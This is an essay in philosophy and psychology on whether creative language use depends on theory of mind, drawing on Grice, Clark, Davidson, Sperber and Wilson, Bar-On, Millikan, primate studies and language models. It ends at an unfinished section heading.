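# Whether Creative Language Requires a Theory of Mind, in Animals, People and Language Models

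## What the question asks

Creative language use is the everyday ability to coin words, use old ones in new senses and say new things that suit the situation. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states, such as beliefs, desires and intentions, to others. Many philosophers and psychologists suspect that the two are closely connected, and some hold that nobody could speak creatively without attributing beliefs and intentions to their listeners. The dispute bears on monkeys that give alarm calls, on children who talk for years before they can say what someone with a false belief will do, and, more recently, on language models that write fluent new sentences.

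The psychologist Herbert Clark gave this example in *Making Sense of Nonce Sense* (1983). Ed and a friend both know a man named Max, who occasionally has an urge to sneak up behind people and stroke the backs of their legs with a teapot. One day Ed tells the friend that Max has gone too far: "He tried to teapot a policeman." The friend understands at once. No dictionary lists "teapot" as a verb, and an entry wouldn't help much, because the verb would mean something else after a different story about a teapot.

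On Clark's account, Ed could mean this by the word only to someone with the right background knowledge, and his friend has to infer what he intended. So Ed needs some idea of what his friend knows about Max, and the friend needs some idea of what Ed means. But a simpler description also fits the exchange. Ed remembers Max's habit, the word occurs to him, and he says it. The friend has the same memory, and hearing "teapot" close to "policeman" brings it back. On this description, neither thinks about the other's mind, and each makes the same connection separately because they have the same memories.

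Clark's story doesn't show which of these descriptions is right, because Ed and his friend know the same things. The difference would show if a stranger joined them. If Ed foresees that the stranger won't understand, and so mentions Max's habit, he is keeping track of what someone else doesn't know.

### Three senses of "creative"

Productivity is the capacity to form and understand an unlimited number of new sentences from known parts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), people can understand a large, perhaps infinite, collection of complex expressions the first time they meet them, and the traditional explanation is that an expression's structure and the meanings of its parts together determine its meaning. New words can be productive in the same way, as in Clark's example "chartreuseness". Anyone who knows the colour word and the ending "-ness"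 can work out by rule what it might mean. Clark lists six senses (the state of being chartreuse, the quality of being chartreuse, an instance of either, and so on), and the rule fixes all the possible senses before anyone uses the word.

In innovative use, by contrast, a speaker uses a word in a sense that no convention supplies, or coins a new word, and the hearer understands it. Nobody could list the possible senses of "to teapot" even in principle, because someone can always think up another. Its sense on a given occasion depends on who is talking to whom and what they both know. Clark calls this a nonce sense, a sense for the occasion, and he found many in the newspaper. The humorist Erma Bombeck, quoting her daughter on the search for a roommate, wrote that "our electric typewriter got married", meaning the roommate who owned one. She also wrote that stereos are a dime a dozen, meaning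 people who own stereos. A reader relying only on a dictionary would find a sensible but wrong meaning for the stereo sentence, about record players, and would look no further.

Hearers need different kinds of information to understand different lexical innovations. In *The problem of lexical innovation*, the philosopher Josh Armstrong (2016) describes a post office attendant who offers to measure a package with a "koba" while an oddly shaped ruler lies on the counter, and a teenager with a leash who explains that "Mupsy" loves to greet strangers with a lick. These words are new to the hearer, though perhaps not to the speaker, and the ruler and the dog are in plain view. By contrast, when a prison guard reports that an inmate has managed to "houdini her way out of her cell", nothing in the empty cell explains the verb. The hearer has to know who Houdini was and work out which fact about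 him the guard is alluding to. Armstrong holds that understanding an innovation takes both knowledge of linguistic form and information about the speaker's intentions. That is convincing for "houdini", but it is easier to imagine a hearer working out what "koba" means by looking at the counter.

The linguist Noam Chomsky uses the phrase "the creative aspect of language use" for an idea he found in Descartes, and it doesn't require unusual words. Asoulin (2013), in *The Creative Aspect of Language Use and the Implications for Linguistic Science*, sets out three conditions. First, speech is unbounded, so speakers can produce and understand any number of sentences they have never met. Second, it is free of stimulus control, so a person can talk about elephants when there are no elephants nearby, nor anything else that could count as the cause. Third, it is appropriate to the situation in a way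 that other people recognise. Carchidi (2024), in *Creative Minds Like Ours?*, stresses that all three conditions have to hold together. A program that strings words together at random by the rules of grammar would meet the first two, but its sentences wouldn't fit the situation. A smoke alarm responds appropriately but fails the second condition, because smoke controls when it sounds.

An answer for one of these senses need not hold for the others. A theorist can explain productivity with words and rules for combining them, without mentioning a hearer, so there is little reason to expect productivity to depend on theory of mind. Innovative use seems the most likely to depend on it, at least where the hearer must find one sense among indefinitely many. For the creative aspect of language use, the argument is mostly about appropriateness. Asoulin quotes Chomsky's remark that others recognise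 speech as appropriate because the thoughts it evokes in them correspond to the speaker's own, which seems to suggest a role for theory of mind. Yet in *Language and Mind*, Chomsky (1968) also insists that someone who speaks with no concern for changing a hearer's behaviour or thoughts is using language just as much as someone who has that aim. Innovative use also doesn't require productivity, since a speaker with thirty words and no grammar could still stretch one of them to fit a new case.

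*A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes creativity within fixed rules, for which it quotes Chomsky, from uses that break the rules, such as metaphors. The research question behind its test concerns slang, neologisms and norm-breaking expressions. A high score would therefore be evidence about innovative use, but hardly any evidence about freedom from stimulus control.

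### Four questions that people run together

Someone who asks whether a parrot or a chatbot "really talks" may be asking whether it uses language creatively, attributes mental states to others, has beliefs and intentions itself, or understands what it says.

Ordinary cases show that having beliefs, attributing beliefs to others and understanding language are different abilities. A dog waiting by the door may well believe that its owner is about to come in, without having any view about what the owner believes. (Some philosophers deny that the dog believes anything, but they need an argument for that.) A singer who has learned an aria by ear, in a language she doesn't speak, has beliefs and attributes beliefs to other people. But she doesn't understand the words she is singing, and the librettist deserves the credit for any brilliant coinage in them.

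The four questions are easy to confuse because, when an adult talks, the answer to all of them is yes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (September 2026) traces how much has rested on this. Descartes took the appropriate use of words or other signs to be the only reliable outward indication of thought, and Alan Turing, though he differed from Descartes in other ways, also treated conversation as important evidence of intelligence. The paper then argues that language models disrupt the practical association between language and thought, because they produce long, novel and fitting text, which people habitually read as expressing somebody's beliefs and intentions. While only people talked, inferring a mind from creative speech was safe enough in practice, and people had little reason to check which of the four questions they were answering.

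### Goals, beliefs and the false-belief test

Theory of mind consists of several abilities, and a creature can have some without the others. Bettle and Rosati, in *The primate origins of human social cognition*, distinguish abilities including working out what others are trying to do, what they can see, what they know, and what they wrongly believe. Attributing a goal means, for example, seeing a woman's moving hand as reaching for an apple because she wants it. Researchers can test for this without words. For instance, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys wait more patiently for a person who tries to give them food but fumbles it than for one who teases them with it.

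Attributing a belief to someone means representing how they think the world is, whether or not they are right. Suppose a woman who wants her apple leaves the room, and somebody moves it from the table to a drawer. An observer who attributes only this goal to her will expect her to go to the drawer, while an observer who also attributes a belief to her will expect her to go to the table. When her belief is true, both observers make the same prediction, so an experimenter can't tell them apart. The standard test therefore uses a belief that was true but has become false.

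The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the classic false-belief test in 1983. A child watches a boy called Maxi put his chocolate in a cupboard and go out. While he is away, his mother moves the chocolate to another place. The experimenter then asks the child where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes back. The right answer is the cupboard, but children under four typically name the new place, reporting where the chocolate is instead of where Maxi thinks it is. In a harder version, the child has to say what one person believes about another person's belief. Non-verbal versions instead measure where infants or apes look, or for how long, as the character returns.

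Neither a pass nor a fail is conclusive. A child may fail because the experimenter's question confuses her, and a subject may pass without attributing beliefs to anyone. The philosopher Stephen Butterfill's work on *minimal theory of mind* distinguishes theory of mind ability, which is being able to exploit or influence facts about others' mental states, from theory of mind cognition, which is representing those states as such. An animal that had learned the rule "others go back to where they last saw the food" would pass the Maxi task every time without any notion of belief.

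### What each kind of creature could prove

A counterexample could refute either of two claims about creative language and belief attribution. The necessity claim is that only creatures that attribute beliefs to others use language creatively. The sufficiency claim is that any creature that attributes beliefs to others will use language creatively.

| | Attributes beliefs to others | Does not attribute beliefs to others |
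|---|---|---|
| **Uses language creatively** | Fits both claims and proves neither; ordinary adults belong here | Refutes the necessity claim |
| **Does not use language creatively** | Refutes the sufficiency claim | Refutes nothing |

The bottom right cell, for creatures with neither ability, causes the most confusion. If vervet monkeys, which give different alarm calls for different predators, neither speak creatively nor attribute beliefs, they fit the necessity claim, but they would fit equally well if the two abilities were unrelated. Adding more ordinary adults to the top left, where both abilities are present, doesn't help much either, since two abilities can occur together in every human being without either depending on the other. A single well-documented creature in the top right, which speaks creatively but doesn't attribute beliefs, would be stronger evidence than all of these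 cases because it would contradict the necessity claim.

The bottom left cell also bears on the opposite question, whether theory of mind requires language. Bettle and Rosati reason that if language is strictly necessary for some theory of mind ability, then animals without language should not have that ability. The claim that creative language is necessary for belief attribution is logically equivalent to the claim that belief attribution suffices for creative language, so one creature that attributed beliefs without having language would refute both. Language might still help with belief attribution without being necessary for it, a possibility that Bettle and Rosati leave open.

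The table's columns concern only beliefs. A talkative child who attributes goals but not yet beliefs would belong in the top right and would refute the claim that creative language requires belief attribution, but not the broader claim that it requires some theory of mind. If the claim is that people need belief attribution to acquire creative language, then an adult who lost that ability through a brain injury but still talks is not a counterexample.

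### Language models and the main views

A language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word, from the ones before it. It learns by adjusting its internal settings when its predictions are wrong. Developers usually train it further to converse or use tools. They also usually embed it in a larger system, as Carchidi notes of chatbots, so a person typing to ChatGPT is using more than the model alone. Such systems are obvious candidates for the top right cell, but a system belongs there only if its language is creative in a stated sense and it does not attribute beliefs. People dispute both claims.

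The main views differ over which ability comes first, if any does. Followers of the philosopher Paul Grice hold that to mean something is to intend to affect a hearer partly by having the hearer recognise that intention, so speakers who say something new must already be thinking about other minds. Others reply that children, and perhaps early humans, communicate by simpler means and learn to attribute beliefs afterwards, partly with the help of language. Donald Davidson held that no creature can speak, have beliefs or attribute beliefs without being able to do all three. Chomsky regards language as an instrument for freely expressing thought, with or without an audience. Strawson (2018), in *Language without communication intention*, goes further and argues that a language could flourish in a community where nobody had communication intentions. Carchidi maintains that language models are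 not language users in Descartes' sense, whereas more sympathetic readers take the models' performance as at least some evidence of belief attribution or understanding.

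## The case that creative language requires recognising intentions

The argument that creative speakers must think about other minds starts from an account of what it is for a person, rather than a word, to mean something. Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, distinguishes two uses of the verb "mean". If spots on a child's skin mean measles, then the child has measles. Three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full, even if the conductor has made a mistake and it isn't. Grice calls the first kind of meaning natural and the second nonnatural, then asks what a person has to do to mean something nonnaturally.

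### Grice's three clauses

Grice argues that acting so as to give somebody a belief is not enough to mean something. A man who leaves someone else's handkerchief near the scene of a murder, so that the detective will suspect its owner, hasn't told the detective anything. His plan works only if the detective doesn't see through it. Grice therefore adds that a speaker must also intend the hearer to recognise what he is trying to do. Even this is not enough, because Herod meets both conditions when he presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist on a charger. He wants her to believe that John is dead, and he makes no secret of wanting it. But the head is what convinces her, and Grice doesn't think that Herod has told her anything either.

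To find what is missing, Grice compares a photograph with a drawing. Suppose someone shows Mr X a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X. Mr X would become suspicious even if he had simply come across the photograph in his room. A drawing of the same scene wouldn't have that effect unless Mr X took the artist to be telling him something, since the artist might just be doodling. Grice concludes that the artist means something by the drawing, while the person with the photograph means nothing by showing it. On his analysis, a speaker means something by an utterance if the speaker intends:

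1. to produce a belief in a hearer;
2. the hearer to recognise that intention;
3. this recognition to be part of the hearer's reason for forming the belief.

Requests work the same way, with an action in place of the belief. The word "reason" rules out some odd cases. Grice imagines telling a man that a special grunt is supposed to make him blush. From then on, the man blushes whenever he hears the grunt and recognises the intention behind it. Grice thinks the grunt doesn't mean anything, because recognising the intention causes the man to blush without giving him a reason to.

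Researchers describe how much thinking about minds something requires in orders of intentionality, which count nested mental states. "She wants you to run" is first-order because it mentions one mental state, and "she wants you to believe there is a leopard" is second-order because it mentions two. In Clark's story, Ed tells a listener, here called Ann, about their friend Max, saying "He tried to teapot a policeman". The first clause requires that Ed intends Ann to believe something about Max, which is second-order. The second clause requires that Ed intends Ann to recognise that Ed intends Ann to believe it, which is fourth-order. The third clause specifies a role for that recognition but doesn't add another order.

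Ed is in the outermost of these four states himself, so he has to represent the other three: Ann's recognition, his own intention and Ann's belief. His plan succeeds if Ann recognises that he intends her to believe something about Max, which requires her to represent two states, his intention and the belief he wants her to have. She would have to represent all four only if she also recognised that he wanted her to recognise his intention.

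This seems to require a lot of thought for a remark about a teapot, and critics object that young children talk without being capable of it. Grice himself says he does not want to fill conversation with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences", and he thinks speakers seldom formulate their intentions explicitly. People ordinarily assume that a speaker intends what the words normally convey, and they need a good reason to assume anything else.

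The clauses also face counterexamples. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* mentions a student who tells an examiner that the Battle of Waterloo was in 1815. The student means it, but isn't trying to make the examiner believe it, because the examiner already does. People who write private diaries also mean what they write, though they have no audience. These cases count against the clauses as a definition of all meaning, but they are a weaker objection to an argument about innovative use, which by definition involves a hearer who understands.

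### The argument from innovative use

Grice complained that theories on which a sign means whatever belief it tends to cause can't explain what a speaker means on a particular occasion, which may be quite different from the sign's standard meaning. He was sympathetic to the more radical view that a word's general meaning depends on what people mean by it on particular occasions. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a Gricean can still say that conventions are useful, because conventional words are good evidence of the intention that determines what the speaker means.

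In innovative use some of that evidence is missing, and this suggests an argument:

1. When a speaker uses a word innovatively, no convention supplies the intended sense, so the hearer can't simply decode it.
2. Hearers often understand innovative uses anyway.
3. They do so by working out what the speaker intends.
4. The speaker relies on their doing so.
5. Therefore speaker and hearer both attribute mental states to each other.

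Nobody who has read a newspaper column will dispute the second premise. The first is close to being true by definition, though linguists have tried to get round it with rules. The third carries most of the weight, because it is a claim about how hearers understand, and the second premise leaves that open. The fourth is a similar claim about speakers. (The primatologists Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth have used related reasoning about why monkeys don't coin words.)

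The conclusion is also about mental states in general, but a hearer who attributes an intention to the speaker might not attribute any beliefs. To show that the hearer also attributes beliefs, the argument needs a more detailed account of what the hearer works out.

### How Ann understands "teapot"

Clark offers such an account, developed with the linguist Eve Clark. They think speakers and hearers follow a convention for new verbs made from nouns. The speaker uses the verb for a kind of situation that he has good reason to believe the hearer can easily work out from their shared knowledge. It must be the only such situation that fits. The thing named by the noun plays one part in it, and the people or things named elsewhere in the sentence play the others. This is consistent with the first premise, because the convention tells hearers how to look for a sense of "to teapot" without supplying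 one.

Ann first needs to know what a teapot is and notice that Ed has used the noun as a verb. She can then work out that Max did something to a policeman and that a teapot was involved, as any English speaker could. But Max might have hit the policeman with a teapot, sold him one or hidden one in his car. To work out what Ed means, Ann needs to know that Max has a habit of stroking people's legs with a teapot, and to assume that Ed is relying on her to know this. Ed's introduction, that this time Max has gone too far, fits this reading because it suggests that Max has done this before but has now chosen the wrong person.

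If Max were instead a stage magician who ends his act by appearing to turn a volunteer into a teapot, the same sentence from Ed would report a conjuring trick that went wrong. The words, their dictionary meanings and the grammar are the same in both versions, and only what Ed and Ann know about Max has changed. If Ed knows Max only as the magician and Ann knows him only as the man who strokes legs, each will have a sensible meaning for the verb, but they will misunderstand each other.

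A rule might supply the sense of some new verbs, but not of "to teapot". Linguists have proposed rules for turning nouns into verbs. One gives "to nail" the sense of making a nail hold something in place, and another gives "to porch the newspaper" the sense of causing the newspaper to be on a porch. The second rule works well for a reader who has never seen "porch" used as a verb. But "to teapot" would need one rule for stroking the back of someone's leg, another for stroking the ankle, another for turning someone into a teapot, and a new one for every other sense a speaker might intend. As Clark points out, a separate rule for every occasion is hardly a rule. So the first premise holds for "to teapot" but is less certain for "to porch".

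Clark makes a similar point with phrases built on names. A photographer who asks someone to "do a Napoleon for the camera" wants a hand tucked inside a coat. Someone who writes that Hitler hoped to avoid doing a Napoleon in Russia is referring to a winter campaign. Most readers know both facts about Napoleon, so they can't tell from that knowledge alone which one a speaker means. Clark thinks they have to consider what the speaker intends. But the words "camera" and "Russia" also help a great deal.

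### Davidson on malapropisms

Donald Davidson reached a stronger conclusion about conventions in *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs* (1986). The title comes from Mrs Malaprop, a character in Sheridan's *The Rivals* who confuses words that sound alike. When she says "a nice derangement of epitaphs", she means "a nice arrangement of epithets", and the audience understands her even though "derangement" doesn't conventionally mean "arrangement".

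Davidson describes such exchanges with two pairs of theories, where a theory is a way of assigning meanings to someone's words. The hearer's prior theory is how he is prepared to interpret the speaker before she speaks, and his passing theory is how he actually interprets her on this occasion. The speaker's prior theory is what she believes the hearer's prior theory to be, and her passing theory is the one she intends him to use. Mrs Malaprop's hearer has a prior theory on which "epitaphs" means inscriptions on tombs. He finds that her sentence makes no sense on that theory, and arrives at a passing theory on which "epitaphs" means epithets. Communication succeeds because their passing theories match, even though their prior theories didn't.

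Since a passing theory may fit only one speaker on one occasion, nobody can have learned it in advance. Davidson infers that there is no such thing as a language, if a language is what many philosophers have supposed, a shared system that people first master and then apply. Bar-On (2019), in *Crude Meaning, Brute Thought*, notes that he and Grice agree at least on this, that people can communicate successfully without shared conventions. (They disagree about whether anyone could have the necessary intentions before having a language.)

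Malapropisms support the first two premises well. Their support for the third is less clear, because a hearer might repair "epitaphs" just by finding a similar-sounding word that fits the sentence. They don't support the fourth, because Mrs Malaprop thinks she is using the right word and so isn't relying on anyone to work out an unusual sense. A speaker who makes no error can also unintentionally leave hearers to work out what a word means. Clark mentions a woman who told a newspaper that "bouldering" was great cheap entertainment. To her this was evidently an established word for climbing on boulders, but readers who had never met it had to work out its meaning, and were able to.

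Davidson's definitions of the speaker's theories include beliefs and intentions about the hearer. But he uses these theories to describe what speaker and hearer can do, without claiming that people consciously know them or that their brains contain them. Such a description can be accurate even if the mechanism behind the ability is much simpler.

### From unusual words to all speech

In *Relevance* (1986), the book that set out relevance theory, Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson extended this argument from cases where the dictionary has no suitable meaning to all speech. They hold that a hearer can never fully work out what a speaker means just by decoding the words, and that conventional sentences differ from "to teapot" only in how much evidence the words provide.

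*Nonhuman Primate Communication, Pragmatics, and the Origins of Language* (Scott-Phillips, 2015) explains this view by contrasting two models of communication. In the code model, the sender turns a message into a signal and the receiver turns the signal back into the message. Many bacteria communicate this way. Each cell releases a molecule, and the cells change their behaviour when its concentration passes a threshold. In the ostensive model, the speaker gives evidence of an intention and the hearer draws an inference from it. The evidence need not be linguistic. In Sperber and Wilson's example, someone who is asked how she is feeling pulls a bottle of aspirin out of her handbag. No code pairs a bottle of aspirin with the message that one is unwell, but the person who asked can easily infer that this is her answer.

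Sperber and Wilson replace Grice's three intentions with two. The informative intention is to make something apparent to the hearer, such as that the speaker is unwell. The communicative intention is to have the hearer recognise the informative intention. They don't need Grice's third intention, because they separate understanding from believing. If Ann recognises what Ed wants her to believe about Max, she has understood Ed, even if she thinks he made it up.

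Their account of how hearers find the right interpretation relies on relevance. An interpretation is more relevant the more useful conclusions the hearer can draw from it, and less relevant the more effort it takes her. Hearers consider interpretations in the order they come to mind and stop at the first that is relevant enough. If Alice asks Bill to the cinema and he says that he has to work, the literal meaning doesn't answer her question, so she goes on to conclude that he isn't coming.

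An experiment by Clark shows how much hearers add to ordinary words. His assistant telephoned restaurants around Palo Alto and asked either "Do you accept American Express cards?" or "Do you accept credit cards?" Every restaurateur who was asked about American Express and accepted it just said yes. Of those asked about credit cards, 46 per cent listed the cards they took. Clark argues that they inferred different goals from the two questions. A caller who names one card probably has only that card, whereas someone who asks about cards in general still needs to know whether hers is accepted. The result is good evidence that hearers go beyond the literal question, but weaker evidence that they reason about goals each time, since a restaurateur who has taken many such calls may have learned that the general question usually leads to a second one.

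Scott-Phillips maintains that the ability to attribute mental states is necessary for ostensive communication "almost by definition", although he grants that researchers dispute how much of this ability speakers need. He is right about the definition, because a creature that can't recognise intentions can't take part in communication that consists in expressing and recognising them. But the definition doesn't establish that every successful conversation or new word is a case of ostensive communication, and Sperber's own work gives a reason to doubt that they all are.

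### Sperber's three strategies

In *Understanding Verbal Understanding* (1994), Sperber describes three strategies a hearer might use, which differ in how much the hearer takes for granted about the speaker. The last column of the table gives the order of the thoughts the hearer attributes to the speaker while searching for an interpretation.

| Strategy | What the hearer assumes | What the hearer accepts | Order of attribution |
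|---|---|---|---|
| Naively optimistic | The speaker is competent and honest | The first interpretation that is relevant enough to the hearer | None |
| Cautiously optimistic | The speaker is honest but may misjudge what the hearer knows or finds relevant | The first that the speaker might have thought relevant enough | First: "he thought this was relevant" |
| Sophisticated | The speaker may be neither competent nor honest | The first that the speaker might have thought would seem relevant enough | Second: "he thought I would think this was relevant" |

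If Ann is naively optimistic, she hears "teapot", remembers Max's habit, finds that the remark now makes interesting news, and stops there. She has understood Ed correctly without considering his mind at all.

This strategy fails if Ed has misjudged what will come to Ann's mind. Suppose Max's sister has told Ann that Max has given up stroking legs and now throws teapots at people, but Ed hasn't heard. When he says that Max tried to teapot a policeman, Ann first thinks of throwing, which is certainly interesting. A naively optimistic Ann accepts that meaning and misunderstands him. A cautiously optimistic Ann realises that Ed can't have expected her to think of throwing, because he doesn't know about it, and concludes that he meant stroking a leg.

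Hearers need the sophisticated strategy to understand lies. Suppose that Ed has invented the incident to put Ann off Max, and that Ann knows Max was in hospital all week, with Ed visiting him every day. Ed then can't have thought the story would truly inform her. If Ann assumes that he is honest, she will find no interpretation that he could have thought worth her attention. If she uses the sophisticated strategy, she sees that Ed thought she would find the story worth hearing, and she understands the lie without believing it.

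If the naively optimistic strategy is sometimes enough for successful understanding, then hearers can sometimes understand speech, including brand-new words, without attributing intentions to the speaker. Sperber's account also challenges a sharp division between codes and mindreading. Scott-Phillips quotes Gloria Origgi and Sperber as holding that nobody has proposed a third way communication could work. A naively optimistic hearer seems to come close to using one, because no code contains the sense she finds and she isn't thinking about the speaker's intentions.

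A defender of the argument can answer that the first relevant interpretation is correct because Ed chose his word with Ann in mind. If he did, this would support the half of the conclusion that concerns speakers.

### Could memory and context do the work?

Some research suggests that hearers could do much of their task using ordinary memory. *Eponymous verb phrases and ambiguity resolution* describes experiments on phrases such as "do a John Travolta". The researchers accept Clark's point that readers can't look up a sense for such a phrase and have to create one. They propose that readers do this by retrieving salient information from memory, much as they do with ordinary ambiguous words. They first collected people's interpretations of each phrase to identify the dominant ones, then wrote stories that favoured either the dominant interpretation or a less common one. They concluded from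 the time readers took to judge paraphrases that dominant meanings have a privileged position. The fact about Travolta that comes to mind most easily therefore has an advantage, whoever is speaking. Readers might still reason about intentions, starting from whatever they remember first, but on this account they could find a new sense without considering the speaker's mind.

Context can also show which meaning of a word is relevant. Grice explains how we tell what people intend with the example of a man at a fire who calls for a "pump" and doesn't want a bicycle pump. But a hearer surrounded by smoke would probably think of the right kind of pump without considering the man's intentions.

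General knowledge can also help with interpreting new verbs. *How nouns surface as verbs* (Yu, El Sanyoura and Xu, 2020) presents a computer model that interprets and produces new verbs made from nouns, using knowledge of the typical situations in which things appear. It matched human interpretations better than the leading language-processing model it was compared with. Knowing what people usually do with newspapers and porches may well be enough to understand "to porch the newspaper", but such knowledge wouldn't help with the Max example, because his habit isn't typical of anyone.

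The fourth premise is open to the same doubt. When speakers adapt what they say to what a listener knows, psychologists often credit them with tracking common ground, the knowledge they share with the listener. Horton and Gerrig (2005) argue that ordinary memory processes can produce these effects. Seeing Ann may remind Ed of Max's teapot because he and Ann have laughed about it together, while seeing a stranger doesn't. Ed would then say "teapot" to the right person without considering what she knows. If Ed speaks from memory in this way and Ann is naively optimistic, he can use a new verb and she can understand it without either of them attributing any mental state to the other.

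The best reply is that this works only as long as their memories agree. Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience Design in Meaning and Reference*, argue that listeners can often settle on a single interpretation only by assuming that the speaker designed the utterance to let them do so. In the case of Max's sister, every cue available to Ann points to throwing: Max's name, the teapot, the remark that he has gone too far, and a vivid memory from the same morning. The only evidence against that interpretation is that Ed doesn't know about the incident she remembers. If Ann nevertheless understands him correctly, she can't have simply chosen the most salient interpretation.

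An associationist could still reply that Ann might remember who was present when she learned each fact, and that Ed's absence that morning might keep the sister's news from coming to mind when he speaks. What came to Ann's mind would then match what Ed knows without her thinking about his knowledge. But Ed might have heard the news from someone else, or been in the room without listening, and people can take such things into account when they learn of them. Ann's memory would therefore have to do more than bring back shared experiences. The more of these cases a memory system handles, the harder it is to say how it differs from a system that represents what Ed knows.

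So the third premise is too strong. Hearers can understand some innovations without working out anyone's intentions, particularly when they share the speaker's memories and surroundings. The premise is much more plausible when what the hearer knows would mislead her. Even then, she often needs only to track what the speaker does and doesn't know, which is less demanding than attributing a false belief to him and far less demanding than Grice's fourth-order intention.

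### Whether speakers must do it and whether they do

People who defend the argument sometimes conflate two claims. One is that creative language could not exist among creatures that don't attribute mental states. The other is that people in fact attribute mental states when they speak creatively. The second could be true even if the first is false, just as people walk to work although they could get there in other ways.

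The exchange between a naively optimistic Ann and an Ed who speaks from memory seems to be a limited counterexample to the claim that creative language could not exist without attribution. Such a pair could keep coining words for each other, but they would regularly confuse strangers without knowing why. A more defensible claim is that using new words successfully with people whose knowledge differs widely requires keeping track of those differences in some way.

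Defining meaning so that it requires Grice's intentions would save the stronger claim. Ed and Ann, in the version without attribution, would then not mean anything by "teapot", and their exchange wouldn't really be language. But Ann would still have learned from Ed, through a verb neither had heard before, what Max did to a policeman. Anyone who wants to know what creatures without theory of mind could achieve will want to count that, whether or not it is called language.

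The claim about what people do needs evidence about what goes on in speakers and hearers. Examples like "to teapot" can't provide it alone, because they show what a hearer has to work out, but only indirectly how she does it. Clark acknowledges this when he leaves it to future research to explain how listeners create the senses that speakers intend. The most useful experiments would be like the story of Max's sister, in which the hearer knows something the speaker doesn't and the two explanations predict different interpretations.

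Some followers of Grice also make a historical claim. The first word anyone used can't have relied on a convention, so it was an innovation for everybody. Bar-On recounts a story Grice told in 1982 about a creature that yelps when it is in pain, then one day yelps on purpose to make another creature think it is in pain. After several further stages, it produces a sign that isn't a natural symptom of anything and relies on its audience to recognise what it intends. Origgi and Sperber likewise hold that our ancestors had to be capable of mindreading before language could evolve. Bar-On objects that this credits creatures without language with nested intentions, which are thoughts as complex as sentences, and that the origin of such thoughts is as hard to explain as the origin of language.

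## The case that communication comes before mindreading

Many people share Bar-On's objection that Grice's story credits creatures without language with thoughts as complex as sentences. Bar-On (2021) points out in *How to do things with nonwords* that such thoughts consist of reusable parts and can contain other thoughts of the same kind, which are the very features that make language hard to explain.

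Children raise the same difficulty, which Włodarczyk (2021), in *Limitations of Non-Gricean Approaches to the Evolution of Human Communicative Abilities*, calls the cognitive load problem. Gricean speakers seem to need to understand false belief, make complex inferences about what others are trying to do, and have fourth-order thoughts. Yet children between one and three talk quite effectively, apparently without any of these abilities. Moore (2020), in *The cultural evolution of mind-modelling*, cites a study in which even twelve-year-olds struggled to keep track of fourth-order thoughts.

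Some Griceans, including Sperber and Scott-Phillips, reply that humans are born with a better theory of mind than other species have. Another reply is that Grice was explaining what makes communication reasonable, not what people think when they communicate. This removes the cognitive load but also the argument that mindreading had to come first, because an analysis that doesn't describe people's thoughts can't show which thoughts came before language. A more modest Gricean could require only that Ann recognise what Ed wants her to believe, which is second-order mindreading. Even then, the audience for the first words would have had to think about beliefs.

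The philosophers Dorit Bar-On, Ruth Millikan, Richard Moore and Bart Geurts each describe a way for communication to begin with less than this.

### Showing without telling

A dog that growls at a stranger shows that it is angry, how angry it is, whom it is angry with and that it may be about to bite. Bar-On calls this expressive behaviour, and her other examples include lip-smacks, grimaces of pain and alarm calls. She argued in *Origins of Meaning* (2013) that an animal can show its state of mind without intentionally telling anyone about it, and that its audience can recognise that state without rationally inferring it. Fear, for example, may simply spread from one animal to another.

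Her more recent account allows for more skill than this. She distinguishes the calls an animal has from what it does with them, since even an animal with a few inborn calls might use and interpret them flexibly. Her example is the putty-nosed monkey, whose males give a "pyow" call in many situations, some without a predator. According to Kate Arnold and Klaus Zuberbühler, monkeys that hear the call try to find out more about the caller. Females who see him staring at a threat add their own chirps, which warn monkeys that can't see him. Bar-On grants that this description needs further checking. If it is right, listeners learn what the call is about by finding out what the caller is attending to.

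Bar-On denies that this takes any concept of attention. Here she follows Millikan, who describes a dog that has learned to tell when a squirrel is about to escape up a tree. The dog can take account of the squirrel's intention without knowing what an intention is. So Bar-On's communicators are sensitive to each other's attention, emotions and purposes, but don't attribute beliefs. In Butterfill's terms, they have some theory of mind ability without theory of mind cognition.

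This explains flexible signalling better than it explains innovative use. Bar-On comes closest to innovation when she discusses the word "this", which has no fixed reference. A speaker says it while nodding or looking at something, and the hearer follows. People can use "this" for things nobody has ever named, but it works most easily when the thing is there to look at. Nodding or looking would also help with Armstrong's "koba", where the ruler is lying on the counter, but not with "houdini". Bar-On thinks it is still an open question how words came to replace and transform expressive behaviour, though a more tractable one than the question Griceans face.

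### Signs that people copy because they work

Millikan explains meaning by asking why a sign is still in use. A sign's proper function is the effect of its earlier instances that explains why it keeps being reproduced. Bees still dance because earlier dances directed other bees to nectar, so that is the dance's function, even if no bee knows it. In *The Language–Thought Partnership* (2014), Millikan applies the idea to kinds of sentence. Statements function to produce true beliefs in hearers, commands to produce compliance, and questions to elicit true answers.

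Millikan (1995), in *Pushme pullyu Representations*, adds that speakers copy words and sentence patterns from each other but don't usually copy whole sentences. She uses this to explain productivity, since people can make new sentences by putting copied words into copied patterns. She also notes that a type of sign can often spread even if it performs its function in only a small but critical proportion of cases. The practice of making statements can therefore survive a good deal of lying and error.

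Bar-On illustrates Millikan's view of hearers with a doorbell. Someone hears it ring and tells a friend in another room, "There's someone at the door." The friend now believes that someone is at the door, much as if he had heard the bell himself. He needn't have thought about what the speaker intended. We would still naturally say that he understood what she intended to communicate, but for Millikan this means only that he ended up with the thought she was trying to get across. He can do that without knowing that she intended it, just as a waiter can fetch the mayor's coat without knowing that it belongs to the mayor.

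On this view, ordinary conversation doesn't require hearers to attribute mental states, but Millikan makes exceptions. To know which John a speaker means, a hearer may have to consider whom the speaker knows. Bar-On reports that Millikan also accepts that completely innovative uses of language may require hearers to consider the speaker's intentions. This is a large concession, because the strongest form of the Gricean argument is about those uses.

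### Simpler intentions, and a theory of mind built with language

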